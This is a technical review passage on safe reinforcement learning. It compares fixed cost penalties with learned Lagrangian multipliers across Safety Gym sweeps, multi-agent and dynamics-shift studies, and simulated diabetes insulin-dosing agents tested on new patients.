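The controlled tests described earlier used three or four fixed weights per task, often so far apart that a good value could lie between them. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tried 25 fixed multipliers per task and compared the best of them with multipliers that adjust during training. They posted the study in October 2025 as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then revised it heavily in March 2026 and retitled it *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

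| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four navigation tasks with the Point robot | Eight tasks, including Hopper, which has a speed limit |
| Fixed multipliers | 25 per task, with a top value between 2 and 8 | 25 per task, from 0.1 to 10 |
| Length of a fixed-multiplier run | 10 million steps | 35 million steps |
| Rescaled gradients | No | Yes |
| Cost limits in the main comparison | 25 | Two per task |
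| Seeds | 10, or 6 for the PID comparison | 10 |

The revised study used 2,480 training runs. The sweep accounts for 2,000 of them (eight tasks, 25 multipliers and ten seeds). The other 480 match the size of the comparison that followed, in which three methods trained at two limits on each task with ten seeds. The methods, all using PPO, were the fixed multiplier that best suited the limit, a gradient-updated multiplier, and a PID-updated one, which also responds to the current excess cost.

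Spoor and colleagues plotted final cost against the multiplier and took the best fixed multiplier to be the value at which the curve crossed the cost limit. A designer can find that value only by running the sweep, so the comparison gives the fixed multiplier as much tuning as it could reasonably get.

### How restrictive a limit is

Each multiplier in the sweep gives one average return and one average cost, so the sweep also traces the return-cost frontier of each task. The slope of this frontier at the cost limit is the measure of restrictiveness introduced earlier.

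In a hypothetical task, the best return is 30 at a cost of 100, 28 at 50, 20 at 25 and 8 at 10. Each extra unit of cost adds an average of 0.04 to the return between costs of 50 and 100, but 0.8 between 10 and 25. At these rates, an agent that exceeds a limit of 50 by five units gains only 0.2, while one that exceeds a limit of 10 by five units gains 4, which is half of what the best compliant agent earns. It is therefore hard to compare the returns of two methods that end at slightly different costs without knowing how steeply return changes with cost.

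A single customary limit can also make some tasks look easy and others impossible. In the GUARD benchmark, for instance, agents that ignored cost still kept it under 25 with every robot. Spoor and colleagues recommend a set of cost limits for each task so that researchers test their methods under both loose and tight constraints.

In the 2025 version, which tested limits from 10 to 200, the frontiers for PointCircle1 and PointButton1 were nearly straight. Spoor and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of how the benchmark defines reward and cost. Returns on the two tasks differ greatly in scale. With a gradient-updated multiplier and a limit of 25, the best return was about 47 on PointCircle1 and about 5 on PointButton1.

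A fixed penalty works worst when the frontier is straight, because a slight change in the weight then moves the agent from one end to the other, as in the earlier example of a fast and a careful policy. This may be why Spoor and colleagues found return and cost so sensitive to the multiplier. A limit on cost avoids this problem because it specifies one point on the line.

Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, differs from both. The revised study set one of its two violation limits at 400, which lets the robot break the speed limit in 40% of the steps of a full episode. The fixed multiplier chosen for that limit was 0.07, below the lowest value in the sweep, so even the smallest penalty Spoor and colleagues had planned to test was too heavy.

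The frontier depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. In a side test on PointCircle1, Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep using five seeds of SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. PPO reached better combinations of return and cost than SAC, and the two frontiers had different shapes. A limit that looks restrictive for one algorithm may therefore be less restrictive for another. They called for more tests of algorithms that reuse stored experience, which the main study does not cover.

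### Sixteen settings

Eight tasks with two limits each give 16 settings. Average cost over the last 5% of training exceeded the limit in 7 of them with the fixed multiplier, 4 with gradient updates and 7 with PID updates.

These counts are less bad than they look, because a method that aimed exactly at the limit and missed by chance would exceed it in about half of the settings, or 8 of 16. The standard deviation of that count is 2, so the difference between 4 and 7 is weak evidence that gradient updates are safer than the other two.

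How far the average cost exceeds the limit matters more than whether it does, but a count of violations treats every excess the same. An average cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25 is roughly one extra unsafe step every three episodes, well within the noise of training. PID's average cost of 27.47 against a limit of 10 is nearly three times what the designer allowed.

It also counts a very cautious agent as a success. Some of the chosen fixed multipliers produced agents that ended far below the limit and earned less return than they could have. A fixed multiplier cannot correct itself during training, whether it is too heavy or too light. Because the value is chosen from a smooth curve through noisy averages, the next ten runs may not fall on that curve.

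In the 2025 version, gradient updates matched the best fixed multiplier on PointCircle1 and PointGoal1 and earned more reward on PointButton1 and PointPush1. Spoor and colleagues had not expected the learned multiplier to win, since in theory it can do no better than the optimal fixed one. They attributed the difference to the path of training. The agent with a gradient-updated multiplier first learned to earn reward and then came back within the limit, while the agent with the fixed one was more cautious throughout and its return rose gradually.

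This trade-off is easy to miss in final results. The extra return comes from a period in which the agent violates the limit, and an average over the last 5% of a run leaves that period out. In a run of 35 million steps, the average covers only the last 1.75 million. The best fixed multiplier does better on violations during training, provided that someone already knows its value.

Spoor and colleagues argue that violations during training may be the wrong target, because Lagrangian methods approach the limit only in the long run. They suggest deploying the best policy found during training. This makes sense for an agent that trains in simulation, but the chosen policy needs a new safety test. If a designer picks the highest-return policy among those with measured costs under the limit, some of those candidates will have qualified because of a lucky batch of episodes, and their true costs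 will tend to be higher than measured.

### What the PID comparison tested

The 2025 version reports PID results in more detail. The table shows the best return after the agent first met the cost limit of 25, and the share of later steps at which cost exceeded that limit.

| Task | Gradient: best return | Gradient: share over limit | PID: best return | PID: share over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
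| PointCircle1 | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| PointGoal1 | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | – |
| PointButton1 | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| PointPush1 | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The PID agent on PointGoal1 never reached the limit, so it has no results. The shares for the other agents start when cost first meets the limit, so they exclude the initial overshoot, usually the largest violation in a run. After that point, an agent hovering around its limit would produce shares of about 44.7% and 47.3%.

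Spoor and colleagues concluded that PID updates shift the stability problem rather than solve it, because they have more coefficients to tune. They tested one setting, with proportional and integral coefficients of 0.0001 and no derivative term, which makes it PI control. These coefficients are very small. With a policy update every 20,000 steps, an excess cost of 20 at every update would raise the integral part of the multiplier by 0.002 each time, so it would reach only 2 after 20 million steps. The gradient rule's step size was 0.035, 350 times the integral coefficient.

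On PointGoal1, where the sweep ran up to 7.5, a multiplier that rises this slowly could easily be too small for the whole run. The proportional term would add only another 0.002 for an excess of 20. The smooth multiplier curves that Spoor and colleagues saw with PID may therefore come mostly from slow changes rather than from the damping that the method is supposed to provide. The experiment is good evidence that PID control does not work with arbitrary coefficients, but much weaker evidence about a tuned controller. The revised study also used a single setting, without a derivative term.

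### A fixed multiplier that is not a fixed penalty

The revised study rescaled the reward and cost gradients to equal length at every update, as Stooke and colleagues proposed to correct for the units of reward. After rescaling, the sweep's multipliers of 0.1 to 10 give cost between 9% and 91% of the weight in each update, and the 0.07 chosen for Hopper gives it 6.5%.

The fixed multipliers in the revised results differ from a constant penalty subtracted from the reward. The penalty in units of reward is the multiplier times the ratio of the two gradient lengths, and this ratio changes as the agent learns. If it rises from 0.2 to 2 during a run, a fixed multiplier of 0.5 gives a penalty that rises from 0.1 to 1. The revised results therefore do not test raw reward penalties, and the chosen multipliers would not work as raw penalties.

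In theory, a fixed multiplier with this rescaling should be unable to select a particular cost, but the sweep produced a range of costs. Noise is a likely explanation. Near an optimum, the measured gradients are mostly random error, whose length doesn't shrink to zero, so the ratio settles at a roughly constant value and the multiplier acts much like an ordinary penalty.

The 2025 version had no rescaling and is closer to the raw case. Its best multiplier rose with task difficulty from PointCircle1 to PointGoal1 to PointButton1, then dropped for PointPush1, the hardest of the four. Spoor and colleagues found no rule for predicting the best multiplier on a new task. They suggested testing whether rescaling would make the best values more similar across tasks.

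### Spread across seeds

Averages over ten seeds can hide what individual runs do. The agent described earlier has a fast policy (return 20, cost 60) and a careful one (return 10, cost 10), which are equally good at a penalty of 0.2. If three of ten runs end with the fast policy and seven with the careful one, the average cost is 25 and the average return is 13, the same as for the best policy allowed under a limit of 25. But none of the ten policies has a cost of 25, and three have costs of more than twice the limit.

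Unlike a fixed multiplier, a learned one adjusts to the constraint cost of its own run, so the penalty rises if the run settles on the fast policy and falls if it settles on the careful one. Averaging over the last 5% of training can still hide swings between the two policies within a run.

In tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Tetteh and Fleming called a method safe only if the worst tenth of its episodes averaged no more than the constraint limit of 25 on every seed. On Hopper, PPO with a learned multiplier averaged 18 by this measure, but at least one of its three seeds exceeded the limit. On HalfCheetah, SAC with a learned multiplier had an average return of 3,255 with a standard deviation of 2,757 across seeds, so the average describes the individual runs poorly.

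The paper's own method, OQ-SAC, uses SAC with a constant multiplier set by hand for each task. It penalizes the predicted average of the worst quarter of outcomes instead of the overall average. The table gives return, then average cost.

| Task | Fixed multiplier | OQ-SAC (fixed) | SAC, learned multiplier | PPO, learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,868, 0 | 3,255, 308 | 3,146, 548 |
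| Hopper | 30 | 2,877, 0.1 | 1,164, 70 | 517, 7.5 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,656, 0.9 | 2,909, 2.9 | 171, 4.1 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1,617, 2.4 | 1,273, 1.6 | 551, 52 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.06 | 4.6, 58 | −0.2, 55 | 5.5, 90 |
| PointButton1 | 0.15 | 1.2, 99 | −2.6, 45 | 7.0, 71 |
| CarButton1 | 0.15 | −0.7, 88 | −0.3, 49 | 4.0, 143 |
| PointPush1 | 0.15 | −0.1, 20 | 0.0, 8 | 0.6, 49 |

Average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on three of the eight tasks with the fixed multipliers, on five with SAC and a learned multiplier, and on six with PPO and a learned multiplier. Most of this difference comes from the four speed-limited tasks, although OQ-SAC also met the limit on PointPush1, where PPO with a learned multiplier did not. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC earned 12% less return than SAC with a learned multiplier, but its average cost was 0 rather than 308, with half the training steps. On Walker2d, one of OQ-SAC's five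 seeds failed the stricter test, with a worst-tenth average of 28.3. On all four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC had a higher average cost than SAC with a learned multiplier. It had a lower average cost than PPO with a learned multiplier on three of them, but earned less return than PPO on all four.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the multiplier, because OQ-SAC also changes how the agent predicts cost and how it explores. Versions that dropped one of these changes but kept the fixed multiplier were also safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming's only direct comparison used one seed on Ant. The run with a learned multiplier had a return of 2,715 at 688,000 steps, but its final policy had a return of −628. They say this run does not establish that fixed multipliers are better in general. The table supports their caution, since ordinary SAC with a learned multiplier had the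 highest return on Ant and a cost of only 2.9.

The hand-set multipliers range from 0.06 to 30, a factor of 500. Tetteh and Fleming attribute this range to the scale of the rewards, which run to tens in the navigation tasks and thousands in the speed-limited ones. A designer who reused a multiplier from one group in the other would make the penalty either negligible or large enough to overwhelm the reward.

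### What a sweep costs

Each run in the revised study took about 23 core-hours, and the whole study took about 57,000, or six and a half years on a single core. Testing 25 multipliers on one task with ten seeds each takes 250 runs, or about 5,750 core-hours and 8.75 billion environment steps.

Each of those runs violates the limit as it learns. If the runs for a task averaged 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, they would take about 219 million unsafe steps. Ten runs with a learned multiplier at the same average would take 8.75 million. In simulation these violations harm nobody, and the sweep only uses computing time. On physical equipment, that many unsafe steps would rule out a sweep of this size long before the computing bill did.

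Few designers would sweep so finely. If cost falls steadily as the multiplier rises, bisection finds the right one of 25 values in five rounds, which takes 50 runs with ten seeds per round. A sweep also yields the whole frontier, so a designer who later changes the limit can read off a new multiplier instead of training again. A learned multiplier needs its own step size and starting value, and *SHAPO* (2026) notes that settings such as the initial multiplier affect the trade-off between safety and return in Lagrangian methods. Trying five step sizes with ten seeds each would also take 50 runs.

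How much tuning a learned multiplier saves therefore depends on whether one setting works for many tasks. In the 2025 version, Spoor and colleagues used the same step size and starting value for the gradient-updated multiplier on all four tasks. This multiplier matched or beat one chosen separately for each task.

The case for learned multipliers is much stronger when there are several constraints. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied an agent of the kind used for computer-controlled video game characters. It had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained each combination for three million steps.

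When the marker requirement was the only one, the agent met it at all seven weights, and at several of them it was also good at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 runs produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs produced such a policy.

The two successful runs in the second search used a marker weight of 0.10 with a lava weight of 2.0, and a marker weight of 0.25 with a lava weight of 1.0. The grid also contained 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0, and both failed. So the weights cannot be tuned one at a time. Chance may also have played a part, because only one agent was trained for each combination. A fourth requirement would bring the grid to 2,401 runs, nearly as many as Spoor and colleagues used for eight tasks.

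Roy and colleagues instead gave each requirement its own learned multiplier. They kept the multipliers from growing without bound by making them and the weight on the main reward add up to 1. Someone also has to choose the limits, a part of tuning that advocates of limits often leave out. In earlier experiments on simulated robots, researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to learn the typical range of costs. Roy and colleagues avoided this by counting only whether a behaviour occurs at each time step, so that the limit is a share of time that a designer can state in advance.

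### Other sweeps

Fixed penalties do better in sweeps on small environments. Jiang and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10 in a grid world. The three largest weights gave high reward within the limit, while a weight of 0.001 had much the same effect as no penalty. The acceptable weights spanned a wide, tenfold range, but the penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the limit, so a large weight does not penalize an agent that stays under it.

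*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) gives the clearest result in favour of a penalty. In another grid world, the agent had to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the available states while meeting a safety constraint. The comparison method, which updates a multiplier alongside the policy, kept oscillating around the constraint even after tuning. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, the penalty method met the constraint substantially more often, and the size of its penalty parameter made little difference. The experiment used ten seeds, but a grid world is much simpler than a robot controlled by a large network.

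*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) swept fixed penalty coefficients on five simulated robot tasks and found the familiar trade-off between reward and violation. Coefficients of 0.1 or less often led to higher reward and more violation, while 1, 10 and 100 usually reduced both. No coefficient reliably satisfied the constraint. However, these agents combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search that selected policies on reward alone, and experience from that search could pull the agent back towards reward whatever the penalty. The result is therefore better evidence about that combination than about penalties in general.

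*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found only small differences in violation rate between a tuned fixed multiplier and an adaptive one, and neither was consistently lower. The paper studies agents that improve from one episode to the next without changing their network's parameters. The tuned value came from a sweep of eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. A fixed rule picked the one with the lowest violation rate among those that did not clearly reduce return on the training tasks. On one task, CarGoal, no value met the return condition, and the agent used the smallest, 0.3.

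The adaptive multiplier in that study peaked at between a quarter and a half of its permitted maximum on the training tasks, within the first three episodes on most of them, and then declined slowly. Either a constant multiplier that performs about as well must be too low at first and too high later, or the exact level must matter little on these tasks.

A designer can also sweep the limit of a learned multiplier, which should move the agent along the frontier. In the 2025 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues trained the gradient-updated multiplier at six limits from 10 to 200, and cost approached the limit in every case. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained PPO with a learned multiplier on a harder racing task at limits of 15, 25 and 35, but the approach failed, and tighter limits only led to larger violations. Part of that increase is arithmetic, since an agent stuck at a cost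 of 60 exceeds a limit of 35 by 25 and a limit of 15 by 45. Each limit had one seed and a million training steps, one thirty-fifth as many steps as in Spoor and colleagues' later runs, so the multiplier may not have had time to work.

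## Compliance in environments not seen in training

Training with a fixed penalty and training with a learned multiplier both produce a neural network that maps observations to action probabilities. The network runs without the penalty weight, the multiplier λ, the cost limit and the critics, which are used in training. A standard agent therefore keeps the same policy if hazards become denser after training. Any difference in how often the two approaches break the limit in a new environment has to come from differences between the policies they produce.

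The state-augmented agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is an exception because its multiplier keeps changing after training, but it still switches between policies it learned in the training environment.

An environment can be new in several ways. The layout may be a fresh draw from the training distribution, the hazards may be denser, or the safety rules may have changed. The same action may also have a different effect, because the floor is more slippery or a medical agent is advising another patient. Most results so far concern fresh layouts. Researchers have published much less on changed hazards and dynamics, and most of that work tests protective devices rather than comparing a fixed penalty with a learned one.

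### Fresh layouts and few layouts

Ray and colleagues randomized Safety Gym's layouts because earlier benchmarks, such as the Atari games, required little or no generalization. Because agents train on a new layout in each of 10,000 or more episodes, their costs on held-out layouts would probably be close to their final training costs.

A gap between training and testing is more likely when an agent learns from only a few environments. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton and colleagues (2019) found that agents that performed perfectly in their training environments could still fail dangerously in new ones. In a grid world, averaging the predictions of several networks reduced these failures, as did blocking actions that a classifier labeled dangerous. Similar methods did not clearly help in a harder video game. Researchers could run the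 same kind of test with a cost limit in Safety Gym by restricting the training layouts and holding out the rest.

Some formal guarantees also cover only new trajectories drawn from the training distribution. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) run a trained policy many times to estimate upper and lower bounds on its probability of violating a constraint. Their proof assumes that training trajectories are representative of those in deployment, and a change in hazards or physics breaks that assumption. They also train the policy further on generated states where its safety is uncertain, which tightened the bounds more than random disturbances or extra exploration did.

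### Two transfer problems

Ray and colleagues proposed two ways to use Safety Gym to study transfer. One gives a trained agent the same task with new safety rules. The other keeps the safety rules and changes the task.

Moving an agent from level 1 to level 2 makes hazards denser, and in two of the three tasks it also changes which collisions count as unsafe. Hitting a vase in Goal or a pillar in Push counts as unsafe only at level 2, so an agent could learn at level 1 to knock into these objects. Button has the same kinds of unsafe element at both levels, which makes it the best test of density alone. To test a new task under the same rules, a designer could move an agent from PointGoal1 to PointPush1, since only hazards count as unsafe in both.

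A cost limit transfers to a new task more easily than a penalty weight does. A limit of 25 unsafe steps means the same thing whether the robot is reaching targets or pushing a box, whereas a suitable penalty weight depends on the task's reward. This helps only if the agent keeps training, because a frozen policy uses neither the limit nor the weight.

If training resumes in the new environment, the Lagrangian multiplier starts updating again. Suppose denser hazards raise the optimal multiplier from 1.5 to 2.5. With an integral step size of 0.01, a plain Lagrangian agent has to accumulate 100 units of excess cost before λ reaches the new value. A fixed penalty would stay at the old weight, and the agent would remain over the limit until the designer raised the weight.

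No published work appears to compare fixed and learned penalties on either transfer problem, or to test level 1 agents at level 2. The 2019 benchmark, SafePO and OmniSafe all trained a separate agent in each environment. Stooke and colleagues came closest to testing a change of rules by raising the cost limit partway through training, but they kept the hazards and the task the same.

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) studied whether an agent that adapts to a new task still behaves safely in the old one, using two grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple. The method starts from a safe policy and a list of unsafe actions in each state. It computes a range for every weight in the network such that any policy within those ranges chooses a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one. The agent then trains on the new task, and after each update the method clips any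 weight that has left its range.

Anisimov and colleagues compared clipping with elastic weight consolidation, which subtracts a quadratic penalty when important weights move away from their old values. Agents trained with the penalty stopped following the old task's safety rules, while the clipped agents provably kept following them. The researchers explain that a strong enough reward in the new task can outweigh the penalty. This resembles the argument against fixed penalties on cost, although here the penalty applies to changes in the network's weights. The guarantee for clipped agents requires a finite or discretized set of states, an agent that always takes its most probable action, and a complete list of unsafe actions. It covers only the old task, so the agent may still be unsafe in the new one.

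### More agents and more obstacles

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained groups of three agents among three obstacles and tested them with up to 21 agents or obstacles. They report almost perfect safety rates and high success in the larger scenes. A learned policy chooses a nearby target for each agent, and a separate controller adjusts every movement to keep the agent a minimum distance from its nearest neighbours. The controller uses no multiplier or penalty weight.

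The minimum distance includes room to brake:

$$\text{margin} = d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here d₀ is a constant, v is the closing speed between the agent and the obstacle, and a is the agent's maximum deceleration. With v = 2 m/s and a = 1 m/s², the braking distance is 2 m. Each agent checks only its nearest neighbours, so the same rule applies with three obstacles or 21.

The controller requires an accurate model of how the agents move and brake. If a slippery floor halved the braking capacity, stopping would take 4 m, but the controller would still leave only 2 m plus d₀. The experiment is good evidence about denser surroundings, but it does not cover changed dynamics.

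### Changed dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, studied robots whose friction, mass or gravity can change from one episode to the next without the agent being told. Their method includes a fixed penalty weight. During training, the agent maximizes its predicted reward plus a constant α times a safety score:

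$$Q_{safe}(s,a) = -\frac{\text{future cost from actions near } a, \text{ weighted by their probability}}{\text{average future cost in state } s}$$

If the policy puts 30% of its probability on actions near a, those actions have an average future cost of 20, and the state's average future cost is 10, the score is −0.3 × 20/10 = −0.6. Multiplying all costs by ten does not change the score, so α does not depend on the units of cost, although it still depends on the scale of the reward. A policy that never incurs cost has a score of 0, so the penalty does not change which of these policies has the highest reward.

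The agent also estimates the current dynamics from its recent experience. Before each step, it samples several candidate actions, predicts where each would lead and discards those that come too close to an unsafe state. The required distance depends on how wrong its predictions have been. Kwon and colleagues report a better balance of return and safety than their baselines on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including tasks with friction or gravity outside the training range. This result comes from combining the fixed weight, the dynamics estimate and the filter, so it does not show that a fixed penalty alone generalizes better than a learned one.

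Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, links the risk of violations to the size of the change. His agent summarizes recent experience as a point in a learned space and forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance A between the two points is the size of the expected change. The agent compares A with C, a threshold based on changes after which earlier runs had recovered safe behaviour. When A exceeds C, the agent tightens its limit on predicted risk and replaces actions that exceed it. It can also subtract a penalty from the reward:

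$$r - \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{A}{C} - 1\right)\hat c$$

where ĉ is the action's predicted risk and β is a constant. A Lagrange multiplier grows after violations have occurred, whereas this penalty grows when the agent expects a change it may not recover from.

Tomashevskiy's theoretical analysis of risk depends on the forecast and on C, which comes from training runs. If the change is unlike anything in those runs, both can be wrong. He tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic, with ten seeds and 20,000 training steps. The method mainly reduced violations just after the traffic changed. Filtering did more to reduce the worst risks, while the penalty further reduced violations just after a change. The baseline had no safety mechanism, so the experiment does not compare the method with an ordinary fixed penalty or a learned multiplier. The traffic pattern had a 50% chance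 of changing at every step, so it changed much more often than most real conditions do.

A general bound shows why risk grows with the size of the change. Suppose that, for every state and action, the new environment's probabilities for the next state differ from the old ones by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Two episodes with the same frozen policy, one in each environment, can then be paired so that each transition separates them with a probability of at most ε. After t steps, the probability that they have separated is at most tε. If a step costs at most 1, the average cost of a T-step episode can rise by at most

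$$\Delta J_c \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an ε of 0.00002, the cost of a 1,000-step episode can rise by at most about 10, so a policy with a cost of 15 would still meet a limit of 25. The bound assumes that the starting states, the policy and the cost function do not change. It is also useless for many simulators. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, even slightly different friction leads to a different next state, so ε is 1.

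### Diabetes advice for new patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight constrained algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal or both. The patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food, and the agent cannot observe these traits directly.

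The study covered type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, in children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers trained each algorithm on a single virtual patient for five million steps with three seeds. They then froze the policies and tested them for seven simulated days on patients not used in training.

They reported three clinical measures: time in range, a risk index and glucose variability. They compared training patients with new ones on the first two. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is 0 at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions, reaching about 7.7 at 70 and 180 mg/dL. They gave a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe performance.

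| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
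| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both standards on the training patients but neither on new ones. The eighth, PCPO, never learned to control glucose. The way an algorithm handled its constraint made little difference to its results on new patients. Time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points for the five methods with a learned multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, FOCOPS and CUP) and by 10.6 points for CPO. On new patients, the seven working algorithms all had a time in range between 74% and 78%.

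These results do not show that the policies broke the cost limit they trained under, because Kwon and colleagues chose to report clinical measures instead of the training cost. The limit was 100 per simulated day, and the cost combined several penalties for low, high and fast-changing glucose. By the paper's formula, a patient whose glucose stayed at 230 mg/dL all day would have a cost of about 100 but spend no time in the target range. A policy could therefore fail the clinical standards on a new patient while still meeting its cost limit.

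The size of the drop is also uncertain. In the appendix, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range on new patients averages 78.8% over the three types of diabetes, compared with 75.2% in the main comparison. The figures for CPO are 80.0% and 76.7%. The drops would be about 7 points instead of 10 with the appendix figures.

Training on a single patient is also a severe test. An agent trained on many patients, as Safety Gym agents are trained on many layouts, would probably lose less compliance on new ones. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on individual patients is scarce.

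### Filtering actions at test time

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter to the same policies without retraining them. The filter takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair. It makes a pair less likely to be chosen if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a similar upper threshold. Below 60 mg/dL, it gives emergency carbohydrates and blocks insulin. The prediction model adapts to each patient by reweighting a set of learned glucose patterns to fit that patient's recent data.

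The table gives time in range and then the risk index for new patients, from the appendix.

| Group | PPO-Lagrangian, no filter | PPO-Lagrangian, filter | CPO, no filter | CPO, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 78.7%, 5.5 | 85.8%, 3.9 | 81.7%, 4.8 | 86.9%, 3.2 |
| Type 2 with pump | 80.1%, 4.9 | 93.6%, 2.5 | 82.3%, 4.7 | 95.2%, 2.0 |
| Type 2 without pump | 77.6%, 6.0 | 81.8%, 4.9 | 75.8%, 6.2 | 80.2%, 5.3 |

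The paper's headline gain of 13 to 14 points applies only to type 2 patients with a pump. In the other two groups, the gain was between 4 and 7 points. A separate table that pools all three groups shows gains of 5.6 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 3.5 for CPO.

A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It blocked insulin when glucose was low or falling and forced a dose when glucose was very high. For PPO-Lagrangian with type 1 patients, this filter cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. The predictive filter cut low-glucose events to 4.0%, with high-glucose events at 2.4%.

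The predictive filter has a guarantee against low glucose. If the model overestimates glucose by more than a margin m at most 5% of the time, and the filter rejects every option predicted to fall below 70 + m, then any option it allows has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL. The experiments used an m of 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's typical error in the main accuracy test. In another test, on unseen data, the average error was above 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups and reached 30 for children with type 1 diabetes, so the guarantee is unlikely to hold for those groups with a margin of 10. The policy can also still choose a bad option, because the filter only lowers its probability.

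The filter mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours, so it could not correct PCPO. It also lengthened the test run for PPO-Lagrangian from 11 seconds to 434, which matters little when decisions are five minutes apart but would matter for a robot that must act quickly. The paper describes the prediction model's training data by age group and not by patient, so the model may have been trained on more patients than the policies were.

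### Does a policy at its limit have any margin?

A common worry about cost limits is that they leave no room for error. If a Lagrangian method works perfectly and the limit is binding, cost ends exactly at the limit of 25, so any change that makes the environment more dangerous puts the agent over it. A heavy fixed penalty may leave the agent well below the limit, which looks safer.

We can test this with the earlier example of a fast policy (return 20, cost 60) and a careful one (return 10, cost 10). Suppose a change after training raises both policies' costs by half and leaves their returns unchanged.

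| Training objective | Return | Cost in training | Cost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Cost limit of 25 | 13 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Cost limit of 15 | 11 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The agent trained with a cost limit of 25 exceeds that limit after the change. A policy's margin depends on its cost in training, whichever method produced it. The heavier fixed penalty gives a margin and the lighter one gives a large violation, and the designer does not know in advance which will happen. A designer who wants a margin can instead lower the limit to 15. This reduces return by 2 units here, and the resulting agent still complies after the change. An agent that kept updating its multiplier would bring its cost back to 25 by using the fast policy in 13% of episodes, with a return of 11.3.

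In practice, Lagrangian agents rarely end exactly at the cost limit. On SafePO's navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was below the limit and TRPO-Lagrangian's was above it.

Lowering the limit protects only weakly against some changes, because cost does not measure how narrowly the agent avoided a hazard. In Safety Gym, the cost is 0 whether a robot passes a hazard by a centimetre or by a metre. Suppose a robot's shortest route runs close beside a hazard, and its path varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the limit allows it to enter the hazard once in 100 passes, it can aim 11.6 cm from the edge. On a slippery floor that doubles the variation to 10 cm, the same policy enters the hazard about 12 times in 100.

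With a limit ten times as strict, the robot aims 15.5 cm from the hazard's edge and still enters the hazard in 6 of 100 passes on the slippery floor. To enter in only 1 of 100 passes there, it would have to aim 23.3 cm away, which would mean fewer than two entries per million passes on the original floor. Widening the hazards by 12 cm on each side during training, or training on both floors, would be a more direct remedy. These remedies work equally well with a fixed penalty.

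The diabetes results give rough evidence on margins. Among the seven algorithms that learned the task, a risk index one point lower on the training patients tended to go with an index about a third of a point lower on new patients, though seven algorithms are too few for a firm estimate. Even CUP, which had the lowest risk in training, ended above the clinical standard on new patients.

### The missing comparison

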